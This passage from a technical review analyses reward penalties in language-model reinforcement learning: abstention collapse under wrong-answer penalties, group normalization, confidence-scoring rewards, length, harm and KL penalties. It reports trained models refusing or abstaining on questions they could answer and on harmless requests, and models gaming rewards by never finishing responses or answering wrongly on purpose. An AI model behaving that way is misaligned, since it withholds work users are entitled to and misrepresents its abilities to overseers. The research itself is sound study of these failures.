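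Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5, and not answering scores 0. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, so it gains an average of 0.45 points by answering an easy question and loses 3.4 by answering a hard one. Averaged over all questions, it loses about 1.5 points per question if it answers everything and gains about 0.2 if it answers only the easy half. But if a weight affects the model's willingness to answer all questions, the hard ones push that willingness down much more strongly than the easy ones push it up. The model may stop answering both kinds before it learns to tell them apart, and by then the gradient that would bring back the easy answers is almost zero.

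Che and colleagues find that this collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every training question loses score on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions for different questions depend on shared weights and on a confidence signal with a limited range.
- During training, the model itself chooses whether to answer or abstain.

In the simplified policies the paper analyzes, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. A larger λ makes the first condition easier to meet. A model with 55% average accuracy meets it only when λ is above about 1.2, though λ = 1 may be enough on hard questions. According to the paper, when AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that scores models this way, launched in 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models it covered scored below zero.

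The KL penalty cannot rule out total abstention, because the penalty for never answering has a limit. If the original model answers 88% of questions, that limit is β · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 for β = 0.01. In the example above, the original model loses about 1.3 per question, so never answering scores far better than the starting policy. The KL divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the current one, would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but developers don't normally use it.

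### Why the reward rises during the collapse

In the example, the average reward starts at about −1.3 and climbs toward 0 as the model abstains more. Che and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. On a chart this looks like ordinary learning. A model learning to answer only the easy questions would pass through the same negative values on its way to 0.2, so the two cases look alike until the reward levels off. A chart of the share of questions answered would show the problem much earlier.

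The collapse isn't necessarily permanent. The model still answers occasionally, and those answers gradually shift toward questions it is likely to get right. Eventually the average reward for answering becomes positive, and the model starts to recover. But recovery time grows exponentially with how much the shared confidence signal has to strengthen. In simulations with λ = 4.5, one policy began answering again after about 33,000 units of training time, while others still hadn't after 10 million.

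The proofs cover much simpler systems than a language model. The main proof assumes a policy with four parameters, a fixed accuracy on each question and exact gradients. A second proof lets the model's answers change during training, but requires separate weights for answers and refusals. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for both, so whether it collapses has to be tested by experiment.

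### The experiments on 1.5B and 7B models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. About 80% of the questions were hard for the model, which answered them correctly 15 to 35% of the time. It answered the other 20% correctly at least 90% of the time. The first word of each response had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of an answer. They trained all the model's weights and did not use group normalization, so group normalization can't have caused the results.

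On 500 questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and to below 0.00002 by step 8,000. This happened in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

The researchers used a control experiment to trace the collapse to the hard questions. They repeated the training with the same random draws but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping the KL penalty on those questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1 throughout. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient measured 0 and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108.

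This is strong evidence that penalties on some questions can stop a model from answering others it should answer. At 95% accuracy, answering is worth about 0.7 per question even with λ = 4.5. But the experiment doesn't show that a smaller penalty would have avoided the problem. The automatic grader put accuracy on the hard questions at about 23%, so the average over the whole mixture was about 37%. At that average, answering everything would give a negative score for any λ above about 0.6, so even λ = 1 would meet the first condition. The researchers also chose the mixture to meet that condition.

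The larger, 7-billion-parameter model had only one run. It was more cautious at the start, answering about half of the questions it knew when it could abstain. Its median probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. The collapse would have looked permanent if the run had stopped at step 6,000, but the median returned to 1 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The average reached only 0.65, so some questions were still affected.

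Both models come from the same family, and both had to decide in the first word. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens when a model can reason first and then decline in its own words.

### What group normalization does to a penalty

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to one prompt. Four are correct and earn 1, and four are wrong and earn 0. Group normalization turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, a gap of 2.

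Now suppose that one of the wrong answers is also dangerous, and the developers give it a large negative reward.

| Reward for the dangerous answer | Advantage, correct | Advantage, ordinary wrong | Gap | Advantage, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | 1.44 | −1.98 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.28 | −2.62 |
| −100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 | −2.65 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 barely changes the size of the dangerous answer's negative advantage, which can never exceed √7 (about 2.65) in a group of eight. But it removes nine tenths of the remaining difference in advantage between correct and ordinary wrong answers. The ordinary wrong answers also get a positive advantage, so this group's update makes them more likely. If the answers that scored zero were abstentions instead, the model would learn almost nothing from this group about whether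 to answer or abstain.

The damage is limited to groups that contain a penalized answer. When one answer in ten is dangerous, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with fewer than 1% when one answer in a thousand is dangerous. A heavy penalty can therefore outweigh the task reward early in training but do little harm later, once the model rarely gives dangerous answers.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the gap stays at 1 for any penalty. The dangerous answer has an advantage of about −9 at a penalty of 10 and −88 at a penalty of 100. The gradient also grows with the penalty, however, and the training code may clip it.

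Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, provides separate experimental evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a reward's size. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the difference in rewards came from this extra term, and normalization scaled it up to full size. Agents trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward all collapsed to success rates of 0 or 1%, and the size of their advantages showed no trend across the weights. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents without the extra reward. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test rare penalties, because the extra reward was a bonus applied at every step.

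### When almost every response is an abstention

If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the rewards are r and seven zeros. The mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r| · √7/8, so r cancels. The answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The average push toward answering is then proportional to

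q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. Che and colleagues conclude that, once answers are rarer than about one per group, GRPO treats every λ as 1. For λ = 4.5, the learned threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5. A question with q = 0.6 then gets a push toward answering, although each answer loses 1.2 on average under the stated rule.

When the model averages more than one answer per group, the push has the correct sign again. The two effects balance near one answer per group, so a model that could set its answer rate separately for each question would settle near that rate for questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82. How often it abstained on these questions would then depend on the group size, and doubling the group size would make it answer them about half as often, even with the same penalty.

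Even when the sign is right, λ has little effect on the strength of the push. Che and colleagues calculate that, for questions with q = 0.3 and groups of 256 responses of which 5% are answers, raising λ from 4.5 to 200 makes the push against answering only about 12% stronger. Without the division, the same increase would make it 49 times as strong. They checked these predictions by training a four-parameter decision rule on signals from the 1.5B model. When answers were rare, the push was the same for every λ they tried.

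If the model answers in one of every thousand responses and abstains in the rest, about 99% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from them. Some training setups discard these groups and generate new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the average reward update per generated response.

The same problem can stop a confident model from learning to abstain. If it answers a question wrongly eight times and never abstains, every response earns −λ, so every advantage is zero, whether λ is 1 or 1,000. The penalty has no effect on what the model learns from that question until it abstains at least once.

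Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that groups with identical rewards were common when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. In one run with groups of four, 55% of the groups were entirely wrong and 14% entirely right. Training raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. When they instead gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group, accuracy reached 73.8%. With groups of eight, the original method reached 81.7% and the fixed advantages 85.8%. So a moderate penalty can greatly improve learning if normalization doesn't remove it. However, their model could not abstain, and if abstaining were worth 0 on a fixed scale, a group made up entirely of abstentions would still give no signal.

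### Penalties that worked, and one that was too large

*TruthRL* (2025) trained models by GRPO with rewards of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, and reported no collapse. Under the usual reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, the models soon almost stopped abstaining, but with the penalty they kept abstaining at a meaningful rate. Over training with the penalty, they abstained less in groups that included a correct answer and more in groups where abstaining was the better choice.

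*TIAR* (2026) starts from the same rewards but criticizes them for fixing the threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's other answers to the same prompt that are correct. Abstaining then earns 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. The break-even point is still 0.5, since an attempt is worth 2p − 1, but the difference between the better and the worse option doubles. According to Che and colleagues, this method and the one in *TruthRL* both reduced false answers without runaway refusal.

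These successes are consistent with the collapse because both methods use a penalty of 1. Group normalization can't reduce λ to 1 when it is already 1, and a model with average accuracy above 50% doesn't meet the first condition for collapse. The successes show that a mild penalty can work, but not how a model would respond to a penalty of 10 or 100.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, while training the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems with numerical answers. The model's initial accuracy was 70%, so if it answered every problem, its rewards and penalties would cancel out at λ = 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering.

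At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, or about 2.9, the model still answered 94% of the time. Answering everything should have lowered its score at first, but its accuracy passed the new threshold of 75% within 40 steps, after which answering raised its score. At four times the break-even penalty, or about 9.4, the model needed 90% accuracy for answering to raise its score. It reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, then stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. As with the agent on the narrow path, the outcome depends on whether the model improves enough before it stops answering.

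With the larger penalty, the model even abstained on problems it had always solved before training. An optimal policy would answer those problems at either penalty, so the larger penalty produced a worse policy on them. Of these language-model studies, this one comes closest to a strict test of distortion, but it covers only one small model and two runs at the larger penalty. The researchers also sampled only eight answers per problem. A model that solves a problem 85% of the time has a 27% chance of getting it right eight times in a row, so some of the problems it "always" solved may have been below the 90% threshold, though probably not all of them.

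A penalty of 100 would make this worse. The threshold for answering would be 99%, and answering a question with q = 0.98 would lose about 1 on average. But 85% of groups of eight answers to that question would have no errors, so most groups would contain no evidence that the model should abstain.

### Training the model to report its confidence

Che and colleagues propose keeping the penalty for wrong answers out of training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developers choose a penalty λ and show the answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). They can change λ later without retraining the model.

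The training reward for the confidence is based on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If Y is the outcome, the full reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

For an answer with probability q of being correct, the average gradient with respect to the confidence c is 2(q − c), which always pushes c toward q. The gradient does not shrink when the model is underconfident, because the model still answers and its answers are still graded.

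Che and colleagues show that the reward for correctness, α, must be above 1 for greater accuracy to increase the average total reward at every level of accuracy. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 2, trying to answer correctly and reporting 30% confidence earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

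They trained the 1.5B model this way on the same mixture of questions, with α = 2. The share of questions it would answer at λ = 4.5 rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. A small added component estimated each model's confidence from its internal state after the model had read the question. The results support the scoring method, but they don't show that a model can learn to express its confidence to a user, because neither model stated its confidence in words.

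In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to follow each answer with an analysis of what might be wrong and then a confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On mathematics, the gap was 0.10 rather than 0.26, and accuracy was nearly the same.

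### Why the confidence penalty needs a limit

The Brier score can never exceed 1, but the *logarithmic score*, another standard way to grade forecasts, has no upper limit. For a stated confidence c, the penalty is −ln(c) if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, so someone who is almost certain but wrong receives an enormous penalty. Both scores reward honest confidence. Damani and colleagues prove, however, that when a score is combined with a finite reward for correctness, only a score with a limit can ensure that a less accurate answer never earns a higher total reward.

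The table gives the average reward, for a model that reports its confidence honestly, when a correct answer earns 1.

| Chance of being correct | With the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A better answer always earns more under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The penalty for an unexpected success causes this. A model that reports a confidence of 1% and is right earns 1 for the answer but loses 4.6 for the confidence, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score.

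A larger reward for correctness reduces the problem but can't remove it. With a reward of 5, small gains in accuracy still lower the total reward when the chance of being right is below about 0.7%. Even an agent that learned perfectly would deliberately give wrong answers to the questions it finds hardest, because the unlimited penalty changes which policy is best.

Under their own reward, an honest model with accuracy q earns q² on average. This curve is almost flat near zero, so a model that is right 1% of the time gains very little by improving slightly. The reward corresponds to α = 1 in Che and colleagues' formula, and this flatness is why they require a larger α.

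Training a model to report its confidence removes the penalty λ from training, but when λ is large, errors in that confidence can cause large losses. Che and colleagues show that the average loss from using an inaccurate confidence is at most (1 + λ) times its average error. For an error of 0.03, that limit is about 0.17 per question at λ = 4.5 and about 3 at λ = 100. Damani and colleagues' model had an average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy on types of questions it had not trained on. Developers who want a 99% confidence threshold would need much more accurate estimates.

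## Length, safety and KL penalties in language-model training

Developers also penalize responses that are too long or could cause harm, as well as drift from a reference model. In the experiments below, models gave overlong or harmful responses roughly half the time before training, so neither penalty was rare at first. The KL penalty for drift applies to every token throughout training.

### Penalties for running out of room

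A model that reasons before answering can write thousands of tokens, and the training program stops it at a maximum length. A truncated response has no final answer, so the grader normally scores it as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound.

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time when it can finish, but the length limit cuts off 40% of its responses. If long responses are as likely to be right as short ones, 32% of all responses are cut off on the way to a right answer, 8% are cut off on the way to a wrong one, and 12% finish with a wrong answer. All three groups are penalized, so about three in five penalized responses contain good reasoning.

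*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, identifies penalizing truncated responses as a source of noise. The researchers trained a 32B model on mathematics with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Plain GRPO scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Excluding truncated responses from the update made training more stable and raised the score to 36.

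The project then introduced a gradual penalty. A response of up to 16,384 tokens lost nothing. Beyond that, a response of n tokens lost

(n − 16,384) / 4,096,

which reaches 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earned 0.5. The score rose to 41, but this doesn't show that a gradual penalty beats masking by 5 points. Each run added one technique to the run before, and a change to the clipping rule had already brought the score to 38. The remaining 3 points are worth about one problem on a 30-problem test.

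He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested masking more closely and decided against it. They trained a 7B model that already reasoned at length, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which truncated about 40% of its responses at first. Truncated and wrong responses both scored 0. The model's average score was therefore

(share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish),

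so it could improve by being briefer or by being right more often. In the first 100 steps it mostly became briefer. Truncation fell steeply, and accuracy among finished responses also fell before it began to recover. Some of that fall may reflect a change in the mix, because hard problems need long responses and more of them would now finish.

He and colleagues then compared three ways of treating truncated responses.

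| Treatment | Effect on truncation | Overall training accuracy | Accuracy of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Mask after computing the group's mean and standard deviation | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Mask before computing them | Rose | Fell | Rose |

He et al. call the last result a form of reward hacking. Training still penalized wrong answers but not responses that ran past the limit. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by never finishing its response, just as a model that loses points for wrong answers can avoid losing them by saying "I don't know".

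With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which responses seldom reach, all three versions had the same accuracy on the AIME. The penalty also shortened responses. In the project's main 7B mathematics run, which used no mask, the first stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy. When later stages raised the limit, both length and accuracy increased. The penalty therefore did no visible lasting harm, even though it applied to many sound responses early on.

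The starting models may explain why the two projects disagree about masking. *DAPO* started with a base model that had to learn to reason at length, whereas He and colleagues started with a model whose responses were more than twice as long as necessary. Pressure to keep responses short would hinder the first model and help the second. The projects also differed in model size, length limit and reward scale, so this is only a plausible explanation.

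### The same length penalty with two algorithms

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, kept the length penalty fixed and changed how the algorithm scaled it. They trained a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and a score of 0 for anything longer. Both runs subtracted the mean score of each group of 16 responses. One used GRPO, which then divides by the group's standard deviation, while the other divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

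The GRPO and batch-normalization runs shortened responses by about the same amount. AIME accuracy kept falling under GRPO, while under batch normalization it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier advantages. Their measure of advantage variance was 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit and 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit.

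In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The largest advantage was 3.75 with group normalization and 1.88 with batch normalization. These are the advantages of the only correct response in a group of 16 when the standard deviation is 0.25 for the group and 0.5 for the batch.

In the group-normalized run, reward dropped sharply near step 280. Accuracy on the AMC, another mathematics competition, fell below 5% in the middle of training, while the batch-normalized run stayed above 10%. Bian and colleagues think that the large advantages changed token probabilities so quickly that the algorithm clipped many of the updates and lost some of the training signal.

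Success was rare in these experiments. At the start of Liu and colleagues' training, all 16 responses scored 0 for nearly half the prompts, mostly because all 16 were too long. In Bian and colleagues' experiment, all responses scored 0 in more than half the groups early in training. The results therefore concern the noise from a common penalty and provide little evidence about a rare one. They support the wider point that the learned policy depends on the algorithm even when the penalty stays the same, though Liu and colleagues compared only one run of each kind.

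Liu and colleagues recovered the rest of the lost accuracy by also loosening the clipping rule and discarding groups in which every response had the same score. Training cut the model's average response on the AIME from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while its score went from 55.4 to 55.6. They then tried several length penalties that were more elaborate, using the same algorithm, but these only traded accuracy against brevity and did not improve both at once.

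### Fixed and adjusted weights on harm

Developers usually penalize harmful responses by training a second model to score them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used one model to score helpfulness, R, and another to score harm, C, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They trained a language model to maximize R − λC and adjusted λ by the Lagrangian method used in robotics to keep average harm within a limit.

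Training started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses to prompts covering 14 kinds of harm fell from 53% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted weight with seven fixed ones, using GPT-4 to judge each model's responses against the original model's.

| Fixed weight on harm | Result |
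|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | More helpful, at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | More balanced, but worse than the adjusted weight |
| 5, 10 and 100 | More harmless, at the expense of helpfulness |

The loss of helpfulness at high weights isn't clearly distortion, though it resembles the robot arm that stopped reaching for its targets. Since C can be negative, a response that is already harmless earns a bonus for being even more harmless. Suppose a useful and safe answer has R = 3 and C = −2, while a refusal has R = 0 and C = −6. The answer is worth 3 + 2λ and the refusal 6λ, so refusing is better whenever λ is above 0.75. Even a perfectly trained model would then refuse a request it could have answered safely. With a large enough weight, the best response is always the one with the lowest harm score, even if it is useless.

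Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, removed this bonus by replacing C with max(C, 0). Both responses in the example then have a harm score of 0, so the useful one is better at every weight.

They were mainly concerned with a different fault in the average, which they call "safety compensation." If one response has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5, so the pair satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the limit on average while nearly half its responses were harmful. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with the rectified score did.

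Their weight λ can only rise, up to a cap, so in principle it could become very heavy. The update for a harmful response limits the effect, because it is proportional to

(helpfulness term − λ · harm term) / (1 + λ).

The harm term has 90% of the weight at λ = 9 and 99% at λ = 99. Raising λ from 9 to 99 therefore strengthens the push against harm by only a tenth. As with group normalization, it also removes nine tenths of what remains of the other signal, here helpfulness. Harmless responses keep their full helpfulness signal.

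The table compares the two methods, as scored by the same reward and cost models that Peng and colleagues used in training.

| Starting model | Training | Responses scored safe | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | None | 41.6% | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | −1.20 |
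| Llama 3.2, 3B | Rectified | 91.5% | +0.16 |

GPT-4, a stricter judge used on a different mix of prompts, rated 72% of the rectified Alpaca model's responses as safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. The rectified method therefore did better on both measures. But the two methods differ in which responses they penalize as well as in how the weight changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a heavier weight.

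### A guarantee that needs a heavy weight

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, returned to a fixed weight. Their training objective is

J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0),

where J_R is the average reward for helpfulness and J_C is the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest size a reward can have.

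The proof compares the best policy that respects the limit, which incurs no penalty, with the best policy under the penalized objective. The second policy must score at least as high on that objective, so its penalty can't be larger than the extra reward it collects. If rewards run from −R_max to R_max, that extra reward can be as much as 2R_max, so the condition should be λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The published condition is correct when no reward is negative.

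Exact-penalty theorems guarantee zero violation at a finite weight, but they need stronger assumptions than this proof, which assumes only bounded rewards and some policy that respects the limit. The weight this proof requires, however, grows without bound as the tolerated violation shrinks. With rewards between −5 and 5, a tolerance of 0.01 requires a weight of 1,000.

Pandit and colleagues chose the weight in their experiments by trial, without using the formula or R_max. They call it "moderate" in one place and "high-valued" in another. A smaller weight gives a looser guarantee, and sometimes none. Their harm score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for a safe response, so average harm can't exceed a limit of 0.5 by more than 0.5, and a bound that allows a larger excess guarantees nothing. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, any weight below 40 would give such a bound. The theorem covers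 only average harm, so it allows safety compensation, and it describes the best policy rather than the one that training finds.

The experimental results are still encouraging. Pandit and colleagues trained a new harm scorer on individual responses that people had labeled safe or unsafe, then tested each scorer with each of the two training objectives. Human reviewers judged the resulting responses.

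| Harm scorer | Weight | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' | Adjusted | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Dai and colleagues' | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjusted | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed weight did better with either scorer, the opposite of Dai and colleagues' result. One difference is that the new objective stops penalizing harm once the average is below the limit, whereas Dai and colleagues' fixed weights kept rewarding lower harm scores. The prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own collection, so the margin might be smaller on other prompts.

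With the penalty weight λ fixed at 30, every response scored as safe, including responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. But many responses scored low on helpfulness, and Pandit and colleagues think the penalty suppressed useful answers that were close to unsafe but still acceptable. When the weight instead varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe. The two settings differed in both the size of the weight and whether it was fixed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

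### Refusals of harmless requests

If the harm scorer mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones, even a well-behaved model often incurs the penalty. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response advises calling a locksmith, but Dai and colleagues' scorer gives it 0.80, well into the unsafe range. On 1,000 labeled examples, that scorer marked 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe, while the new scorer marked 22 of them as unsafe.

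The older scorer was 58% accurate by those figures, while Dai and colleagues reported 84% to 96% for the versions they trained. The gap is too large to be chance, and the two papers may have used different cut-offs. If the lower figure is right, a heavier weight would mainly teach a model to avoid subjects that sound dangerous.

XSTest, a benchmark for this kind of overcaution, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers judged that Pandit and colleagues' model correctly answered 225 of the harmless prompts and the Safe RLHF model 221. So the fixed weight did not produce noticeably more refusals, at least at the size Pandit and colleagues chose. But the two models learned from different harm scorers, and a more accurate scorer could have offset the effect of a heavier penalty.

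None of these comparisons isolates how the size of the weight affects refusals. Dai and colleagues varied the weight by a factor of 10,000, but they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a response, which doesn't show how often the model refused, because a response can be unhelpful without being a refusal. A direct test would train copies of the same model, each with a different fixed weight, use a harm score that can't go below zero, and count the refusals on a benchmark like XSTest.

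### Why the KL penalty changes the best policy

Designers hope that a failure penalty will stop affecting the best policy once it is large enough. They add a KL penalty in order to change the best policy and so limit reward hacking. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the standard result. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each response y a probability proportional to

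π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and r(y) is its reward.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The best policy gives the better response a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. This policy is different for every value of β, and it approaches the reference model as β grows.

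A failure penalty of C multiplies the odds of a failing response by e^(−C/β). Raising C therefore always changes the best policy, as it does with an entropy bonus, but at ordinary values of β further increases soon have too little effect to matter.

### Code that enforces a different penalty

A program can't add up the divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the responses the model has written. Let ρ be the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. Tang and Munos describe three common estimates:

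- ln ρ, which is correct on average but noisy;
- ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1, which is also correct on average and usually less noisy;
- ½(ln ρ)², which is slightly wrong on average but accurate when the two models are close.

Many training programs put one of these estimates in the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that this often gives the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both ρ for each response and which responses the model writes, but differentiating the estimate captures only the change in ρ.

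With ln ρ, the resulting gradient is zero on average, because its average is the sum of the changes in all the responses' probabilities, and those probabilities always add up to 1. A program with this mistake can plot a KL penalty even though the penalty adds only noise to the gradient.

Differentiating ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1 gives the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the current one. This version appears in several open-source projects and in the published description of GRPO. The squared estimate gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though its value is biased. Adding −β ln ρ to the reward also gives the correct gradient on average, because the policy-gradient formula then accounts for the change in which responses appear.

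The reversed penalty makes a failure penalty much less effective. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives equal probability to an acceptable response with a reward of 0 and a harmful one with a reward of −C. The table gives the probability of the harmful response under the best policy, calculated from Tang and Munos's formulas.

| Penalty C | Intended KL penalty | Reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
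| 1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.05% |

Under the reversed penalty, the risk falls only about tenfold for each tenfold increase in C. A developer who saw harmful responses one time in twenty might conclude that C was too small and raise it a hundredfold, when the problem was the KL term.

The reversed penalty can also act as a rare, heavy penalty. This happens if a model has almost stopped answering questions and answers only one time in 1,000, while the reference model answers half the time. If a single weight controls whether the model answers, the intended KL penalty pushes it back toward answering with an average gradient of only about 0.007β, which is why that penalty failed to prevent the collapse into abstention. The reversed penalty's average gradient is about 0.5β, some 70 times as large. Nearly all of that gradient comes from the one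 response in 1,000 that is an answer, for which 1/ρ is 500. About 37% of batches of 1,000 responses contain no answers. When an answer does appear, its gradient is about 500β, and clipping may remove much of it.

Tang and Munos checked their analysis on problems small enough to solve exactly. With the correct gradient, the policy approached the intended optimum and came closer with more samples. Differentiating ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1 led to the reversed optimum. When the only task was to reduce the divergence, the divergence grew under differentiation of ln ρ, probably because noise made the weights drift.

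Many programs compute a KL gradient for each token and add up the results. The sum leaves out the effect of an early token on everything the model writes after it, so even a correct formula for each token gives only part of the gradient for a whole response.

### When the KL penalty helps training

*DAPO* and many other reasoning-model projects omit the KL penalty, on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. He et al. tested the penalty's effect on their 7B model. After a first stage with β = 0.001, they continued training with the same penalty in one run and without it in another. In the run that kept it, the penalty quickly pulled the model back toward the reference model, and the AIME score barely improved after that.

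This is good evidence against that penalty, but the result may not apply to KL penalties in general. The experiment by He and colleagues used the ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1 estimate in the loss, so by Tang and Munos's analysis it tested something close to the reversed penalty. The reference was also the model from before the first stage, so the penalty pulled the model back from everything it had learned since. Using the first-stage model as the reference would have removed that initial pull.

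He and colleagues also point out that a group of responses with equal scores contributes nothing to the reward part of the update but may still contribute to the KL part. The KL penalty can therefore gain weight relative to the reward as more groups become uniform in score, even though β stays the same.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty in the first stage and dropping it later. They started directly from a pretrained model that rarely reasoned step by step, so the first stage strongly reinforced unlikely tokens to bring out that behavior. This was risky because the program that wrote the responses and the program that updated the weights assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and such differences can build up until training collapses. Tang and colleagues corrected for the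 mismatch, capped its effect on each update, and added the KL penalty to keep the model from drifting too far.

They then trained the original model to imitate the shortest correct responses from the first stage, which reduced the mismatch. In the second stage they removed the KL penalty because they thought it would needlessly restrict exploration. If the penalty did prevent a collapse in the first stage, training with it produced a better policy, even though it lowered the reward of the best possible policy. Comparing the two stages can't confirm this, because the second also started from a stronger model and gave long responses less weight in the loss.
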